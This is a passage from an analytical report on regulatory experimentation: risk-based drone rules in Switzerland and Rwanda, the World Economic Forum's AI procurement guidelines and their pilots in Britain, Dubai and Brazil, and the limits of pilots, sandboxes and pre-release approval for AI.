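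Switzerland's aviation regulator had already developed the method over several years, partly because of Solar Impulse, an experimental solar-powered aircraft whose makers wanted to fly it over cities. No standards existed for such a machine, so officials built a safety case from scratch. They turned this reasoning into guidance for low-level drone flights, and the postal service and the drone company Matternet used that guidance for test flights in 2015. At first the regulator wouldn't let them fly over cows. By late 2018 they had made 2,000 flights over the city of Lugano. By then an international group of regulators was turning the Swiss guidance into SORA, and the European Union's aviation agency had proposed similar rules.

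Rwanda's own regulator had done something similar when it approved Zipline in 2016, accepting test flights and low air traffic in place of a certificate. In 2018, a national regulation extended this approach to every kind of drone. The Centre deserves some credit for helping to turn a favour for one company into a rule that others could use.

### Tanzania and other countries

Tanzania is the Forum's main example of another country using the model. At a drone event there in October 2018, an official from its aviation authority said, "We have taken the regulatory framework that Rwanda has passed", and named Kenya's work as a second model. This shows that Rwanda's rules were useful to people drafting rules elsewhere, but it doesn't show what Tanzania enacted or whether more drones flew there as a result. The Forum used the quotation in the toolkit and in two articles without adding any results.

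It also reported working with 11 other countries on four continents. The Forum would need to show which of them changed their rules, and what happened next, before it could count them as successes.

### Rwanda's drones since then

By 2025, Zipline served more than 900 health facilities in 27 of Rwanda's 30 districts, according to allAfrica. Michigan Public reported in August 2026 that Zipline launched a drone every 50 seconds on average and handled nearly all of the country's pharmaceutical supplies. Zipline had expanded to six countries and made more than two million deliveries, according to *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*.

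In February 2026 the government signed an agreement with Zipline to cover the whole country and start urban deliveries (Zipline, 2026). The money comes from a US State Department award of up to $150 million, which also covers four other African countries. Rwanda also uses drones to spray mosquito breeding sites, according to *Rwanda Puts Technology at Core of Development, Minister Says* (Mwakalebela, 2026). In July, allAfrica reported that the environment authority planned to use drones to catch people burning waste at night.

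There is less evidence of the broad private industry that the 2018 rules were meant to encourage. At a conference in November 2023, the head of a Rwandan robotics school asked the government to relax "stringent regulations" that could hold back research, according to allAfrica. Operators needed a letter of consent from the place they wanted to film, as well as approval from local authorities. The government was still planning a national centre for testing drones and training pilots. Visitors also have to follow rules such as flying only in daylight and keeping away from crowds, according to Visit Rwanda. Some of these restrictions are sensible, but they suggest that small operators found the rules much less "enabling" than Zipline did.

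The risk-based method has lasted. Xinhua's *Rwanda adopts strategy to strengthen aviation safety oversight* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the aviation authority adopted a strategy for supervising all of aviation according to risk, which it called a shift from "a traditional compliance-based oversight model". The thinking behind the drone rules therefore took more than eight years to become official policy for the rest of the authority's work. Rwanda has also helped to develop the method it once borrowed. Its regulators and those of four other African countries worked on the latest version of SORA, according to the organiser of an October 2026 training course in Kigali that Thome (2026) publicised in *The AviAssist Foundation offers new specialised training next month in Kigali*.

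## The Centre's AI projects

In December 2018 the Centre's AI work covered six subjects: guidance for company leaders, government use of AI, the protection of children, new forms of regulator, markets for data, and teaching. The Centre's brochure that month listed opaque algorithms, misuse of data and lost jobs as risks, but not loss of human control over AI or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help build a weapon. The omission isn't surprising, because the projects mostly concerned products that companies and governments could already buy, but it means the Centre's record offers little guidance on those last two risks.

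Few of Krieger's views on AI are on record. The topics of the 2019 podcast interview with Cunningham included AI, connected devices and cybersecurity. According to Cunningham's summary, Krieger discussed how the Centre could bring different groups together to limit harmful uses of technology and encourage good ones. The summary contains no quotations and doesn't specify which rules he favoured. The hope that technology would be "unbiased" comes from Cunningham's own description of the Centre.

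The January 2020 article listed under Krieger's name has more about AI, mostly in his colleagues' predictions. Eddan Katz, an AI project lead, thought AI could adapt lessons for children with learning disabilities, and saw an "urgent need" for systems of accountability. Venkataraman Sundareswaran, a fellow, expected chatbots to change healthcare in 2020. Shubhangi Poddar, of the Indian centre, hoped for faster diagnoses and warned about errors and privacy. According to the introduction, which Krieger may have written, some of the "most-hyped technologies" would reach "full maturity" that year. This was badly wrong for AI, which has become much more capable since.

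### Using public contracts to influence suppliers

The Centre's best-documented AI project produced guidelines for governments buying AI. It began in November 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box. Project overview* (2020), and the first version of the guidelines came out in September 2019, while Krieger was still at the Centre. Fellows from the British government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Salesforce worked on the project with the Forum's staff. Splunk, another software company, helped hold workshops. There is no evidence that Krieger drafted any of the guidelines.

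A government department can refuse to buy software from a company that won't meet its conditions. It publishes those conditions in a request for proposals, scores the bids against them and writes them into the contract. A supplier that breaks them may lose money or the contract. A company that has to test its product for bias to win one large contract may find it cheaper to sell the tested version to everyone. Purchasing would then work like regulation, because it would protect people who have no dealings with the department.

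In its *Guidelines for AI Procurement* (2019), the World Economic Forum argued that government purchasing often strongly influences markets, particularly young ones. The Forum hoped that governments could set a baseline while the industry was still debating its own standards. This is plausible where governments are major customers and ask for similar things, but a supplier with thousands of private customers could ignore one city's unusual demands.

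### What the guidelines asked of buyers

The Forum made ten recommendations, many of which apply before a department has chosen a product. For example, a city that wants help deciding which benefit claims to check for mistakes should describe that problem to suppliers instead of specifying a product, and remain open to a solution without AI. It should assess who might be harmed and decide whether to go ahead. It should also find out whether it has suitable data and tell bidders about any gaps. If its old records come mostly from one district, a model trained on them may be less accurate for people from other districts.

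The city could then buy in stages, which would let it see something working before committing most of the money. The Forum's example was a British scheme, the GovTech Catalyst, which gave five companies up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks. The best two received up to £500,000 each to develop a product over the next year.

The Forum advised buyers to use the contract to ask for documents about the training data and known biases, have the supplier train their staff, and agree how to monitor the system's accuracy once it was in use. It also said that claimants should have a way to challenge a decision, and that buyers should favour open standards so that they could change supplier later.

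Many of these recommendations were weak. For example, the Forum wrote only that a buyer "could consider" requiring independent audits "under certain scenarios". It also warned that the most accurate models can be the hardest to explain, and told buyers to find "the right balance" without saying how. By contrast, Canada's federal rules, which the Forum cited, required a named senior official to sign off an assessment of the algorithm's impact.

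The revised version, the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), gave firmer advice about data. It told buyers to aim for contractual ownership, accept no less than shared ownership of the data a model produces, and make suppliers justify anything they withheld. These terms are important because a city needs to see a system's outputs to check whether the system treats people fairly.

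The main worry about agile governance was business influence, and it applied here too. Deloitte advises governments on AI. Its staff helped to write the guidelines, which used Deloitte's own framework as their example of good data management. The Forum also suggested that bidders give examples of past projects with client references. In *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*, a procurement-law commentary, Sanchez-Graells wanted that suggestion removed because it would favour established companies over new ones. But the Forum's advice on open standards and small suppliers would hurt some large companies, so the guidelines didn't simply serve the firms that helped to write them.

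Sanchez-Graells praised the advice on data but thought that most of the rest identified problems without helping officials to solve them. For example, the Forum told buyers to reconcile a supplier's trade secrets with the public's right to an explanation, a problem that lawyers were still debating. The Forum also assumed that public bodies had skills that most of them lacked. Sanchez-Graells advised other governments to "wait and see" before adopting the guidelines, and doubted that anyone would learn much from the pilots.

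### The British trial and what followed

Britain was the first country to test the guidelines, using its own draft adapted to British law. Computer Weekly reported that the trial would start in autumn 2019, shortly before Krieger left. On 8 June 2020 the World Economic Forum (2020) announced that the business department and the Food Standards Agency had used the guidelines in real purchases. Other bodies, including the transport department and a defence laboratory, had tried them in workshops. Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's head of AI, spoke for the project.

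The Forum reported that this testing had helped the government refine its guidance and write step-by-step documents, which departments were now using. NHSX, a health service technology unit, had also taken up the guidelines. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* referred officials to the Forum's toolkit for more detail.

The announcement gave no example of a supplier that had changed its product or accepted a condition it would otherwise have refused. The World Economic Forum's *Pilot*, a web page introducing the report on the British trial, conceded that using public purchasing for wider social aims "is not straightforward". The Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box. Challenges & Opportunities* (2020), a separate document on the project's findings, named data, people, procurement and ethics as the decisive factors, but these are broad enough to cover most of what a buyer has to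 consider.

In a second trial, Dubai's electricity and water authority used the guidelines to draft and review a proposal for a chatbot that would answer its executives' questions about data. This was a sensible place to start because a wrong answer would do little harm to the public, but for the same reason the trial tested few of the protections that a benefit claimant would need.

The Brazilian centre ran two more demanding pilots in 2021, after Krieger had left. The São Paulo metro, which carries more than five million passengers a day, wanted cameras and software to spot worn track before it failed. The metro used a purchasing procedure designed for products that don't yet exist, set up an independent board to assess the risks, and carried out Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment. The other pilot was at Hospital das Clínicas, the country's largest health complex, which had to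 connect more than 60 separate computer systems and reorganise departments before it could make good use of AI. The lesson was that some institutions need to sort out their data and staffing long before they write a contract.

By May 2022 the toolkit had also been piloted or otherwise used in Bahrain and India. Colombia, one of the three countries that the Forum had named for pilots in 2019, was not on its new list. In *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), the World Economic Forum called the toolkit one of the most replicated projects in its network. But it admitted that, after almost two years of use, "more evidence is needed" that public purchasing could push the market towards ethical AI, which was the main reason for the project.

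The same paper gave a reason why the effect might be small. Conditions in purchase contracts affect only the tools that governments buy, and governments had built many of their AI tools themselves. In a survey of the US federal government, agencies had built more than half of the tools. In a similar survey in Brazil, public bodies had built at least 33 of the 44 tools, and five more with universities and research institutes, which left about six bought from companies. Both surveys date from 2020, however, and governments can now buy powerful general-purpose models that they couldn't build themselves, so purchasing may matter more today.

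The Forum proposed measures of success for future pilots, but most count activities, such as workshops held, guidelines applied and audits planned. None would show whether the public got fairer decisions than under similar contracts written without the guidelines.

*Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a University of Bristol policy briefing, raised a more basic objection. It argued that buyers can't make a quality such as explainability a contract condition when nobody agrees on how to measure it. They would then have to rely on standards written by the industry, which would put AI regulation in private hands. This argument is strong against using contracts in place of law but weaker against using them alongside it, since a department that is going to buy AI anyway needs some conditions.

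### Why AI is harder to test than drones

The Centre ran pilot projects for both drones and AI, but the case for testing this way is stronger with drones. A drone flight has a route, an operator and an end. If a drone crashes, somebody will probably notice, and the regulator can ground the other drones while it investigates.

Software that flags benefit claims might make thousands of decisions in the meantime. A claimant can't easily tell a wrong refusal from a right one, and may not know that software was involved. Officials might discover a bias against disabled people only by comparing many cases. By then some families could have lost their homes, and switching off the software wouldn't get those homes back. The supplier might also retrain the model after the trial, leaving the city with a system that nobody had tested. The Forum recognised part of this problem in 2019, when it wrote that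 the consequences of an AI system often become evident only during its use.

In 2023, the British Food Standards Agency described a tool that shows how much a trial can leave out. It predicted which restaurants and shops were most likely to break hygiene rules, so that councils could inspect those first. The agency did not link it to the Forum's trial. *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses* reports that the agency carried out three kinds of risk and impact assessment and checked the model for bias. But the agency never put the tool into use, so it couldn't fully test how a business would challenge a prediction. Even in use, the most serious mistakes would have been hard to notice, because a dirty kitchen that the model rated as safe might have waited longer for an inspection.

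The agency also planned for a person to check each prediction. This helps, but the Forum warned in its 2022 paper that human review is not a "failsafe mechanism". An inspector who trusts the tool too much may approve its mistakes.

Pilots are still worth running for AI rules because they can expose an unworkable rule before it binds everyone. A city could learn within a few months, without waiting for anyone to be harmed, that no supplier will accept an audit or that its own staff can't understand the auditor's report. The British workshops and the São Paulo pilots produced practical lessons of this kind.

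A short pilot can therefore show whether officials and suppliers can follow a rule, but not whether the rule protects people. Finding that out takes longer monitoring, with access to the system's decisions and the power to withdraw the system. Sanchez-Graells suggested that governments begin with uses that have little effect on individual rights and gain experience before moving to more sensitive ones. This would limit the damage from early mistakes, although officials would still have to be careful about applying lessons from a chatbot to a system that decides who gets benefits.

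### Sandboxes and approval before release

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes for trials of AI systems that are not yet on the market. A company and the supervising authority agree on a plan for the trial, and the authority writes a report at the end. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to other people.

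These European sandboxes differ from the Centre's pilots because they mainly test whether a product complies with a law already in force. The British pilot tested the guidelines themselves, which officials could rewrite freely. Regulators can still use what they learn from a sandbox to improve their guidance. But like any short trial, a sandbox will miss harms that take years to appear.

Some lawmakers want developers of the most advanced models to get government approval before release. When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, this makes more sense than a public pilot. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it to see what happens would be reckless, and a developer that had published it for download could not recall the copies.

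Approval depends on tests that can find the danger in advance and on officials who can judge the developer's evidence. Governments already struggle to judge suppliers' evidence when they buy much simpler systems. A United Nations working group, which Sanchez-Graells quoted in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, found that governments know less about AI than companies do, and that their buyers have "little space and time" to question what suppliers tell them. A regulator could prepare by piloting the approval process on models that are already public. Before any developer had to wait for a decision, the regulator would learn how long the tests take and whether two teams of testers reach the same verdict.
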